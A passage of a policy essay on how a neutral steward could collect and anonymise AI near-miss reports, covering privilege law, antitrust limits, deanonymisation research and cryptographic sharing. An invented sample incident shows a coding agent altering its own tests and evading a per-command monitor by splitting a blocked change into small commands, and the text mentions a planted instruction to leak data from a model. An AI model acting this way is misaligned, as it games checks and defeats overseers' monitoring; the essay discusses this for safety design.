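American hospitals have had a more durable law since 2005. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act lets them send reports of errors and near misses to patient safety organisations, independent bodies that meet federal standards and analyse reports from many hospitals. The reports and their analysis become "patient safety work product", which courts, regulators and professional disciplinary bodies generally cannot obtain or use as evidence. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it faces a fine.

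The privilege does not cover a patient's medical records, or anything a hospital keeps separately from its safety reporting. It also leaves the hospital's other reporting duties in place. Most states require hospitals to record or report some serious errors, so a single account of a surgical error might serve both the state and the patient safety organisation. The act leaves unclear whether the privilege covers such an account.

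In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the estate of a patient who died following spinal surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital sought an incident report that a nurse had written in the hospital's safety system. Kentucky's Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover information that state rules required the hospital to record. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the court held that a hospital may keep everything in the privileged system as long as it also meets its duties to the state. If it does not, a judge can read the privileged files and release whatever state-required reports would normally contain.

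Florida voters amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of medical errors. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the state's Supreme Court held that the federal act did not override that right, and that reports required by state law were not privileged.

Hospitals objected that a state could now defeat the federal privilege by requiring more records. The objection has force, because staff who fear that a plaintiff will read their report may write less. But if the hospitals had won, they could have sent records through a patient safety organisation to hide what the public was already entitled to see. Under federal guidance from 2016, which was close to the state courts' position, a record made to satisfy an outside obligation is not privileged. In 2024 a federal appeals court covering Florida read the privilege more broadly. It held in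 *In re BayCare Medical Group* that a document can remain privileged even if the hospital also uses it for another purpose. A hospital's protection may therefore depend on which court hears the case.

A hospital can reduce the risk by writing two documents. The first gives the state the facts it requires, and the second gives the patient safety organisation an analysis of why the error happened and what might have prevented it. An AI developer could do the same if Congress passed a similar law for AI. However, the two documents can contradict each other, and a hurried engineer may put the candid analysis in the wrong one.

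### How an aggregator can serve a cartel

Agri Stats, a data company, did much of what a steward does. It collected information from competing meat processors, checked and standardized it, and returned it as benchmarks. The Justice Department sued the company in September 2023, alleging that this had raised chicken, pork and turkey prices. According to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*, the participating processors sold more than 90% of the country's broiler chicken and turkey and 80% of its pork.

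The reports showed each processor how its prices compared with those of its rivals, down to particular cuts and packages. A processor that learned it ranked fifth of six on price for boneless chicken breast could raise its price with little fear of losing customers, because most of the alternatives already cost more. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes weekly reports with data as little as six days old, and product categories with as few as two processors. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to grocery stores and restaurants, which could have used them to bargain.

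In a competitive market, high prices should fall towards the average about as often as low prices rise towards it. The government's economist found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats had marked as low as to cut one it had marked as high. After pork processors stopped participating, pork prices fell by up to 14.7%, allowing for other influences. This evidence comes from one side and was never tested at trial, because the parties settled in May 2026. But processors could use such comparisons to raise prices without meeting or agreeing on a price.

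A trusted intermediary can increase the antitrust risk of sharing information because it makes the data more credible. Companies in a cartel have a reason to lie to one another, for instance by claiming to have cut production when they have not. Agri Stats took figures directly from the processors' accounting systems and audited them, so the processors could trust them. The Justice Department lists reliability among the features that make an exchange risky, along with recent data, fine detail and information about prices, output or costs. It also warns that sharing averaged or anonymous data can still harm competition.

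A good steward for near misses also wants recent, detailed and reliable reports, and ASIAS likewise reserves its benchmarks for members. But airlines' safety data do not help them set fares, whereas reports of AI near misses can be commercially sensitive. Rivals who read that a model failed a safety test three weeks before its planned release would learn when to expect it, and perhaps that it would be late. The Justice Department adds that companies may invest less in innovation if competitors can quickly copy their methods, and a developer could make that argument about an expensive monitoring system.

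A steward could remove release dates, prices, customers' names and computing budgets from reports without losing much that a safety engineer needs. It can describe a danger, but it should leave each developer to decide how to respond, including when to release its models. Agri Stats' consultants pointed out products whose prices a processor might raise, and a steward that advised six developers to postpone their next models could appear to be organising a similar restriction of supply.

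The settlement requires Agri Stats to stop reporting sales prices, to stop most reporting on individual companies and plants, and to offer most of its remaining reports to any buyer. Data in those reports must be at least 45 days old on average. Statistics covering at least half of a meat segment's sales must combine data from at least three processors, with none supplying more than 70% of the data. The court has ordered Agri Stats to follow the terms while the judgment awaits approval. The Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) opened 60 days of public comment on 5 June. A near-miss steward could adopt the minimum number of contributors, but a 45-day delay would defeat the purpose of an urgent warning. The steward also could not safely sell the public any report that described a working way to attack a model.

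In addition to its settlement with the government, Agri Stats reached a separate settlement with chicken buyers, which was awaiting final approval in August after ten years of litigation (Martin, 2026, *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms*).

### What the competition authorities currently allow

In health care policy statements from the 1990s, the Justice Department and the FTC said they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each statistic also had to draw on at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of it, and the results could not let readers work out any one provider's figures. Companies in other industries used the same rules as a guide. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them too permissive about information sharing, and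 the FTC withdrew them in July.

The DOJ and FTC also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what should replace them, and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the agencies were still working on new guidelines in July. The most helpful remaining statement is about cybersecurity. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the agencies have taken a favourable view of properly structured exchanges of technical information about cyber threats. Sharing technical accounts of near misses resembles those exchanges more than it resembles sharing prices, but no current guidance covers it specifically.

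AI companies have asked for much broader permission to coordinate. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Days later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already agreed to slow down, to the detriment of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The administration dismissed the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

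A steward should keep its request separate from any request to coordinate slowdowns, because sharing near misses does not require anyone to slow down. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts asked about coordinated slowdowns opposed an antitrust exemption, and several suggested a business review letter instead. To get one, a company or group sends the Justice Department a description of its plan, and the department replies with whether it currently intends to sue. A steward could describe its intake form, what it removes from reports and who sees the results. A favourable letter would not stop a private lawsuit, but it would reassure cautious lawyers and set limits that the steward could point to when a member asked for too much.

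### Compulsory reports in California, New York and the EU

Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
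| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |

The EU's duty applies to the most capable models. Its Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, sets more precise deadlines. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also keep the records for at least five years, so a signatory could not protect itself by destroying its files once a steward had the report.

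These laws mostly concern harm that has already happened. The EU defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property. Three of the four parts of California's definition require injury or other harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If staff stopped an escaping agent before it caused harm, the developer would have to tell California only if the agent had used this kind of deception. A steward would therefore learn of most near misses only through voluntary reports.

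The Kentucky and Florida rulings matter most for the few incidents that are reported to the steward and must also be reported to California. If Congress gave AI developers a privilege like the hospitals', a court might well refuse to apply it to facts that California required the developer to report. The steward's files could also show that a developer had missed the state's reporting deadline. If an engineer filed a voluntary report on 3 March, it would be strong evidence that the company knew of the incident by then. Without a privilege, the state's attorney general could demand that report and seek a penalty from a large developer of up to $1 million per violation.

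A steward could reduce this danger by asking at intake whether the developer might have to report the event to a government, and by making clear that reporting to the steward does not fulfill that duty. If a developer ignored the reminder, the steward would have to choose between telling the authorities, which would destroy contributors' trust, and keeping quiet, which would leave it in the same position as SafeOCS, shielding companies that break the reporting rules.

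California exempts developers' incident reports from its public-records law, but the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to other state agencies and the federal government. From January 2027 the office must also publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Other developers could learn from the summaries that a type of incident had occurred, but an annual total would come too late to warn them and contain too little detail to help engineers prevent a repeat. The reporting law also covers so few large developers that readers may be able to guess which one had the incident.

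## Removing identities when there are only a few firms

A steward for rival firms has to protect the firm as well as the employee who wrote the report, and SafeOCS is legally required to protect both. Deleting names does little to hide a firm with only five competitors. Official statisticians also have to stop readers from guessing which company is behind a published figure. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide for statistical agencies, gives the example of a region with a single mining company. If an agency publishes the region's mining turnover, any competitor who knows the area learns that company's turnover, even though the figure doesn't name it.

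### Three tests for a total

Statistical agencies test a total before they release it. The simplest test requires a minimum number of contributors, usually three. With only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. An agency may need a higher minimum if several contributors might pool their figures, or if one financial adviser works for several of them. It should also count a parent company and its branches as one contributor.

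Under a dominance test, the agency withholds a total if the n largest contributions exceed k% of it. The agency chooses n and k. If one company has 99% of a region's mining turnover, the total is a close estimate of that company's figure, even if 50 small companies make up the rest.

The p-percent rule measures how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest one's figure. Call the total X and the two largest contributions x₁ and x₂. The second-largest contributor knows x₂, so it can work out that x₁ is at most X − x₂. That estimate is too high by X − x₁ − x₂, the combined figure for everyone else. The agency withholds the total if this error is less than p% of the largest contribution:

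X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁.

Suppose six firms report 100 events to a steward in a year. Firm A reports 60, firm B reports 35, and the other four report 5 together. If the steward released the total, B could subtract its own 35 and infer that A reported at most 65. That is only 8.3% above A's true figure, so a 10% rule forbids releasing the total.

| Test | Threshold | Result for the 100 events | Decision |
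|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of contributors | 3 | 6 firms | Release |
| Dominance by the largest | 70% | A has 60% | Release |
| p-percent | 10% | B can estimate A's figure to within 8.3% | Withhold |

The thresholds of three contributors and 70% come from the Agri Stats settlement, so a steward that copied its terms could publish this total. sdcTools considers this kind of combination inadequate because it doesn't account for what the second-largest contributor knows. The older American rule for health care surveys, which limited each contributor to 25%, gave much better protection. The two largest contributors could have at most half of the total, so the second-largest would always overestimate the largest one's share by at least 200%. But with six firms, a steward could publish a total under that rule only if the events were spread fairly evenly.

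Other details in the release can help B estimate A's figure. If the steward mentions that all six firms reported at least one event, B can subtract another four, one for each of the other firms, and conclude that A has at most 61. But if A agrees to the release, the rule has to protect only B. A would put B's figure at up to 40, which is 14% too high, so the total passes the rule.

sdcTools insists that agencies keep the value of p secret. If B knew that the steward had withheld the total under a 10% rule, it could infer that the four small firms together had less than a tenth of A's events. A steward's contributors would probably want to know how well it protected them, so it might need an independent auditor to check the threshold.

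### Subtracting one release from another

Two totals that are each safe to publish can together reveal one firm's figure. For example, five firms might report 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 events for the same year, and the steward would publish the total of 40. If a sixth firm then joined and submitted its records for that year, the steward might update the total to 52. Both totals easily pass the 10% rule, but subtracting one from the other shows that the sixth firm had 12 events. B needed its own figure to estimate A's, but a journalist could do this subtraction using only the published totals.

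The steward could leave old totals unchanged and include a new firm only from the next year. The difference between the two years' totals would then also reflect changes at the other five firms, but it would still be close to the new firm's figure if theirs were steady. The steward could also wait for more firms to join before including any of them, but that could take years in an industry with about six large developers. The same problem arises when a firm leaves.

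Breakdowns by category leak information in a similar way. In one of sdcTools' examples, a sector produces €56,600 million and the agency hides the figure for one of its three subsectors. If it publishes the other two, €47,600 million and €8,002 million, readers can calculate that the hidden one is €998 million, so the agency has to hide a second subsector too. Readers may still be able to work out a narrow range for each hidden figure from the row and column totals. A steward with six contributors and a dozen categories of incident might have to hide most of its table. Adding random noise to the figures would let it publish more of them, but less accurately.

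### What a narrative gives away

Engineers need a written account to learn how an agent got past a monitor, but a written account contains many more clues to who submitted it than a total does. A product name identifies the developer immediately. A date may match a product launch, an unusual tool may appear in the company's job advertisements, and the author's phrasing may resemble their published work.

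Checking such clues used to take a skilled investigator hours, but AI agents can now do it cheaply. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) started with 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They used a language model to summarise each person's posts and remove direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web search to identify the person. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 each. These users had never hidden their identities, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

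Interviews about someone's work are closer to incident reports. In December 2025 Anthropic published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 24 that mentioned published work and matched six to specific publications, for less than $0.50 and in about four minutes each. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection. Both studies relied on manual judgments of the matches, so the true success rates are uncertain.

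To get a firmer answer, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a model write 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They redacted direct identifiers but knew who each interview was about. The five most accurate set-ups each identified 47% or 48% of the people. When the six strongest reported high confidence, they were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could ignore less confident guesses. Cutting off web access helped only partly, since three models still identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

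Wen and Li then tried further protections on 143 interviews that at least one of 12 set-ups had already identified.

| Further protection | Share of text changed | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| Software masks names and similar details | 0.42% | 62% |
| The same, then a paraphrase | 1.50% | 46% |
| A trained model finds identifying passages, which software deletes | 2.64% | 35% |
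| A model replaces true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34% |

After the software masked names, at least one set-up could still identify 85% of the people. Ordinary phrases revealed who they were, such as a role mentioned with a project and a time span. Adding false details gave the best protection in the table, but a steward could hardly do this, because an engineer might act on one. Some models also detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

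### Recognising the writer

The newest models can sometimes name the author of an anonymous text without searching for anything. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, using 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' identities had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000, giving it a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its success rate from 55% to 76%.

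Success depended heavily on the model's familiarity with the person's writing. Fable named 76% of the reviewers it rated most familiar and none of those who were completely unfamiliar to it. AI developers employ many researchers who publish papers, so some of the people likely to write near-miss reports are probably in the familiar group.

An engineer might ask an AI model to write the report instead, but this could identify the company. Desai and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) used trained classifiers to tell five companies' models apart, whereas Opus needed only a prompt. If engineers draft reports with their own company's model, the prose may reveal the source, and so may a long quotation from the agent involved in the incident. A competitor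 might also blame the wrong company, because Opus was right about only 20% of texts from eight other developers' models and attributed nearly all the texts from some of those models to Anthropic.

A steward can remove much of the stylistic evidence of who wrote each report by rewriting every report itself. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), an agent explained what gave away the writers of news articles, and its reasoning guided a rewrite that made them harder to identify while preserving the meaning.

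Paraphrasing hides identities less well when the content is distinctive. In Desai and colleagues' tests, it cut the identification rate on a set of private reviews from about 41% to 15%, but Opus's rate on research papers fell only from 35% to 31%. An incident report full of technical detail may be more like the papers.

### Guessing among six developers

These studies tried to identify individuals, but a competitor reading a near-miss report may only want to know which company sent it. If six developers contribute, each can rule itself out and has five candidates left. Suppose the five are equally likely at first, and the report contains a detail that is five times as likely to come from one of them as from any other. The chance that this candidate is the source rises from 20% to 56%. A second independent detail of the same strength pointing to the same candidate raises it to 86%, and a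 third to 97%.

Such details are easy to find because the developers' products differ visibly. A report about a coding agent that runs in a terminal, or a model built into a search engine, could have come from fewer developers.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) reports the closest experiment to this kind of guessing. People and models had to pick a paper's author from five researchers in the same field, using only the title and abstract. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, was right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 graduate researchers. The human result is a poor benchmark because random guessing would score 20%.

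The model did much worse when the other four candidates worked on very similar problems. Its shortlists then averaged 2.78 names and included the true author 51% of the time, compared with 56% expected for random shortlists of that length. This is encouraging for a steward, because developers that run similar tests on similar agents may be hard to tell apart if a report describes only what they have in common. But the experiment used a weaker model than those now available, and a competitor would see more than an abstract.

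### What the remedies cost

Delaying a report makes it harder to connect with a product launch, but it leaves competitors exposed to the danger for longer. Waiting can also make identification easier. Li warns that more of the scientists' interviews will become identifiable as the scientists publish the work they described. A developer might also describe a near miss in a later safety document, which an agent could match to the steward's report. Models are also getting better at identifying people from their writing, and a steward cannot recall a published report when a better model appears. Fable identified who wrote 31% of a set of Reddit comments, while Opus, which came out less than two months earlier, identified 17%.

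More general language avoids the wait but leaves out details that engineers need. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tried several levels of detail. In its first published results, it gave the five models it had tested colour names such as "red" and "purple", according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) combined results from more than 30 systems and avoided comparing developers. It found that, of two models released six months apart, one had safeguards that took 40 times as much expert effort to defeat for some kinds of request. Without the names, a developer could not look up what the better-protected model did differently. By September 2026, AISI had named OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a headline about unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations. AISI had run that test itself,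 whereas a steward that named a model would expose the company that had reported the problem.

A steward could hide each source among several by combining similar incidents from three firms into one account, but it would have to wait for all three to report. If six firms each meet the same precursor once every two years on average, the steward would wait about 11 months after the first report for reports from two other firms. The merged account could also mislead engineers by combining causes that never occurred together.

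Releasing reports only to members lets them keep more detail and keeps them away from journalists, but the members are the competitors most able to recognise the source. Members could promise not to try to identify it, much as airlines promise not to use ASIAS data commercially, but the steward would probably never find out if someone used a model to guess the source. Smaller developers and academic researchers outside the scheme would also be unable to learn from the reports.

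Whichever remedy it chooses, a steward can test a draft by asking several models to guess which developer sent it, and revise the text until their guesses are no better than chance. It should run open-weight models on its own computers, because sending the draft to a commercial model could disclose a confidential report to one of the contributors. Wen and Li used records of such identification attempts to train the small open-weight model that found identifying passages. Competitors could still recognise the source of a draft that passes, because they may know things about one another that no model has learned.

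### One report at three levels of detail

The incident below is invented, as are the product names.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| As the developer sent it | On 3 March, three weeks before the planned release of Heron 4, our terminal coding agent was working overnight on the Lattice test system. It tried to change the tests it had to pass, and our monitoring model, Sentry, blocked the command. The agent then made the same change through six smaller commands. Sentry checks commands one at a time, and it allowed all six. An engineer noticed the next morning because the tests had finished in four seconds. Sentry now reads the last 50 commands together. |
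| For members | Before a model's release, a coding agent tried to change the tests it had to pass. A monitoring model blocked the command, so the agent made the same change through several smaller ones. The monitor checked each command separately and allowed them all. Staff noticed because the tests finished too quickly. The monitor now reads recent commands together. |
| For the public | During a test, an AI agent got around a monitoring system. Staff noticed before it caused any harm. Developers should check whether their monitoring can detect misbehaviour spread over several steps. |

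The original names three internal systems and reveals a release date, which could also create problems under competition law. The members' version leaves these out, but an engineer could still use it to test another monitor by splitting a forbidden change into small commands. The public version warns of the general problem but omits the kind of monitor that failed and how to fix the problem.

The members' version could still expose the developer. If only one company has publicly described a monitor that checks commands separately, competitors will suspect that the report came from that company. Deleting this detail would lose most of the lesson, so the steward would have to ask the developer's permission, as CHIRP does, or wait until another firm reported the same weakness.

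## Cryptographic alternatives to a trusted steward

A steward normally has to read two firms' reports to find out whether they describe the same weakness. Cryptographers have developed ways for firms to compare or add up their records without anyone reading them. The best known is secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. These methods suit some of a steward's tasks much better than others. If they could do all of them, rival firms would not have to agree on an outsider to trust, and no court could order that outsider to hand over their reports.

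| Task | Can firms do it without anyone reading the reports? |
|---|---|
| Count events across firms | Yes, with secret sharing or encrypted addition |
| Limit what a published total reveals | Yes, with differential privacy, but the noise can swamp a small pool |
| Discover that two firms met the same flaw | Yes, with private set intersection, if both label the flaw identically |
| Compare written accounts | Possibly, with an AI model running in secure hardware |
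| Check that a report is true | No, apart from its format and range |
| Interview the person who wrote it | No |

### Adding numbers that nobody sees

Suppose three AI developers want to know how many times in total their agents switched off a monitor last year. A counted 4 cases, B counted 7 and C counted 1, but none will disclose its count. They can use additive secret sharing, which splits each count into random-looking shares and sends each share to a different server. The arithmetic is modulo 100, so it keeps only the last two digits of any sum.

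A picks two random numbers, 61 and 22. The third must then be 21, because 61 + 22 + 21 = 104, which leaves 4 after subtracting 100. B and C split their own counts the same way.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 22 | 21 | 4 |
| B | 35 | 80 | 92 | 7 |
| C | 14 | 50 | 37 | 1 |
| Sum, modulo 100 | 10 | 52 | 50 | 12 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes the result. The three results add up to 112, so the total is 12.

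The number 61 on server 1 reveals nothing about A's count, because the two missing shares could bring the sum to anything. A thief who broke into that server, or either of the others, would find only random numbers. Combining the shares from servers 1 and 2 would not reveal the count either, because the third share would still be missing. Combining the shares from all three would reveal every count, so different organisations should run the servers, and at least one of those organisations must refuse to collude.

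Secret sharing hides the inputs, but the result can still reveal them. If A and B tell each other their counts, they can subtract their combined 11 from the total of 12 and learn that C had one case. The developers could reduce this risk by having the servers compute only whether the total reached 10. A and B already know that it did, because they had 11 between them, so they would learn nothing about C. But A and C, with five cases between them, would learn that B had at least five.

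### Boston's payrolls

Boston employers have used a version of this method to measure pay gaps since 2015. They had promised their payroll data to the Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local companies, but worried about the legal and commercial risks. Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024), in *PETs in Practice*, report that the outsiders the council asked to hold the data also feared lawsuits. Boston University then offered a system in which nobody would hold the data.

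Each company adds huge random numbers to its pay totals. As Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains, the company sends the masked totals to the university and the random numbers to a third party, which in Boston is the council. Subtracting the sum of the random numbers from the sum of the masked totals leaves the true combined total. The university and the council could unmask any company's totals by combining their data. According to Himmelsbach and colleagues, the employers rely on them not to collude because both have reputations to protect and collusion would create liability.

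*Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* (Lapets, Jansen and colleagues) reports that 114 companies supplied data on 166,705 employees in 2017, about 16% of the area's workforce. The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* lists 134 companies in 2021, and Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) counts 101 organisations and 125,000 employees in 2025. A voluntary scheme that has lasted a decade is good evidence that companies will trust the method. Gaining that trust took two years, which the university spent mostly on explaining the system and making it easy to use. AI developers would need less help with the mathematics, but they would have to agree on what to count, whereas every employer already knows what it pays its staff.

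Errors are hard to repair when nobody can see the inputs. In March 2018 nine companies used a modified version of the system to add up their dealings with local minority-owned businesses. One of them entered a figure above the system's limit of about 4.3 billion, which corrupts the figure in the same way that arithmetic modulo 100 turns 112 into 12. The researchers rebuilt the shares with a higher limit and learned only that this company's figure exceeded the old limit. If the figure had been wrong but below the limit, they would probably never have noticed.

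### MIT's study of cyber losses

Companies are reluctant to admit to near misses, as they are to cyberattacks. MIT researchers built a system called SCRAM to total companies' losses from such attacks. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) had proposed a similar approach for rival banks. SCRAM uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. According to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, nobody can read the result until every participant has used its own key to unlock it.

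The first computation covered 50 incidents at seven large companies, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, although a later paper by the researchers gives the number of companies as six. It identified three kinds of security failure that had each cost the group more than $1 million. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) describes a later round on local governments with 84 participants.

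A more recent round shows how much a total can reveal. In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues collected data from 25 firms in one industry, which reported only four incidents over two and a half years, with losses totaling $580,000. SCRAM also counted losses in broad bands, which showed that two firms had each lost between $50,000 and $500,000 and a third had lost between $5,000 and $50,000. The researchers used these figures to estimate the largest loss at roughly $450,000. Either of the two firms with the larger losses could work out the other's loss to within $45,000 by subtracting its own loss and the third firm's possible range from the total.

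The breakdown by cause reveals more. The firms blamed $75,000 of losses on untested backups and the same amount on a failure to store backups offline. SCRAM splits each loss equally among the failures that a firm blames for it, so both figures probably come from the same incident. In *Advancing SCRAM*, an MIT thesis, Magrefty calculated which individual values were consistent with the published totals and concluded that the totals revealed sensitive information about individual participants.

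### How much noise a small pool can bear

Adding random noise to a total before publishing it makes this kind of subtraction unreliable. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much the result can then reveal. Take any two sets of records, D and D′, that differ only in the thing to be protected, such as one event or one firm. A publishing method M satisfies the limit if, for any set of possible results S,

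P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S).

The privacy parameter ε sets how strong the protection is. With ε = 1, no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the event or firm in the data as without it. To meet this limit for a count, a steward can add noise drawn from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that the protected event or firm could change the count.

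| What the noise protects | Δ | Standard deviation at ε = 1 | Chance that the total is wrong by more than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event | 1 | 1.4 | 0.7% |
| One firm, with its count capped at 10 | 10 | 14 | 61% |

Protecting a single event would leave the three developers' total of 12 fairly accurate but would not stop A and C from learning that B had about seven cases. Protecting a whole firm would stop them, but the total could then easily come out as 30 or as less than zero.

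The noise needed to protect a firm stays the same as the pool grows, so it becomes a smaller share of the total. If firms averaged four events each, the noise would equal 5% of the total with about 70 firms. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2025 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2025) used differential privacy on 3,014 employers' forms, covering more than 816,000 employees. Mayank Varia, who led the cryptographic work, calls the results "very accurate" in Boston University's *How BU's Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*. The six or so leading AI developers are too few to expect the same accuracy.

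They could learn more from simpler questions, such as how many developers had seen agents switch off a monitor, rather than how many times it had happened. One firm can change that answer by only one, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would protect the whole firm. If five of the six had seen it, the noisy answer would fall below 2.5 only about 4% of the time. But each further question weakens the protection. Four questions at ε = 1 give a combined parameter of 4, which allows a result to be up to 55 times as likely with a firm's data as without it.

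Magrefty also proposed turning counts into yes-or-no questions, which participants would sometimes, at random, answer falsely. In another MIT thesis, *Beyond Cryptography*, Pence (2022) devised a weaker guarantee called deniable privacy because SCRAM had few contributors and could tolerate little noise.

### Finding out that two firms met the same flaw

Even with an exact total, two developers would not know that they share a problem. Private set intersection lets each firm find which entries on its own list also appear on a rival's, without seeing the rest of the rival's list. In one common method, the firms agree on a number for every flaw, and each firm scrambles the number by raising it to a secret power.

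In a toy version, each firm works modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. Firm A's secret exponent is 3, firm B's is 5, and both have encountered flaw number 7.

1. A calculates 7³, which leaves 21, and sends 21 to B. B calculates 21⁵, which leaves 14.
2. B calculates 7⁵, which leaves 17, and sends 17 to A. A calculates 17³, which also leaves 14.

The results match because the order of the powers makes no difference. If B had met flaw number 4 instead, the second calculation would have left 3. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly undo the scrambling. A dishonest firm can still pad its list with flaws it has never met, to find out which of them its rival has met.

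The harder problem is giving each flaw an agreed identifier when nobody else knows about it yet. *ExTRUST* (2023) proposes a system for rival states to compare their secret stockpiles of software exploits so that they can disclose the flaws they share. It builds an identifier from the properties of each exploit. If the identifier includes too much detail, two descriptions of the same flaw may not match, and if it includes too little, different flaws may look identical. Software flaws at least have a location in a program, which an agent's misbehavior may lack. When an agent gets around a monitor by splitting a forbidden command into small ones, one developer might record the cause as a deceptive agent and another as a monitor with no memory, so a private comparison of their labels would find no match.

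### AI models in secure hardware

A steward who read both accounts could recognise that those two records describe the same event, and an AI model might too. The developers would have to run the model where none of them could see what it read. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The chip signs a statement identifying the exact program inside. Each developer can check that statement and encrypt its report so that only that program can open it.

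*TRUCE* (2024) proposes using this hardware to test AI models. The model's owner and the test questions' owner would each send encrypted data to the sealed area, which would run the test without revealing either party's data to the other. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography* that a capable model could itself act as the trusted third party, if it kept no memory between tasks and its inputs and outputs were strictly limited. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) develops a similar design that also produces tamper-resistant evidence of what the model computed.

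For near misses, the model could read two developers' accounts and answer only whether they described the same failure. The evidence would show that the agreed model had run, but not that its answer was correct. A dishonest developer might also hide instructions in its own report telling the model to reveal the other developer's report. Restricting the output to yes or no would limit how much could leak.

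The developers would also have to trust the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from chips of this kind, sometimes by physically tampering with the machine. The cloud services that *TRUCE* suggests belong to Microsoft, Google and Amazon, all of which build AI models, so some developers' reports would sit on a competitor's computers.

AI developers do not appear to use any of these methods to share incidents yet. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) includes privacy-preserving incident sharing in its list of suggested projects.

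### False answers and unasked questions

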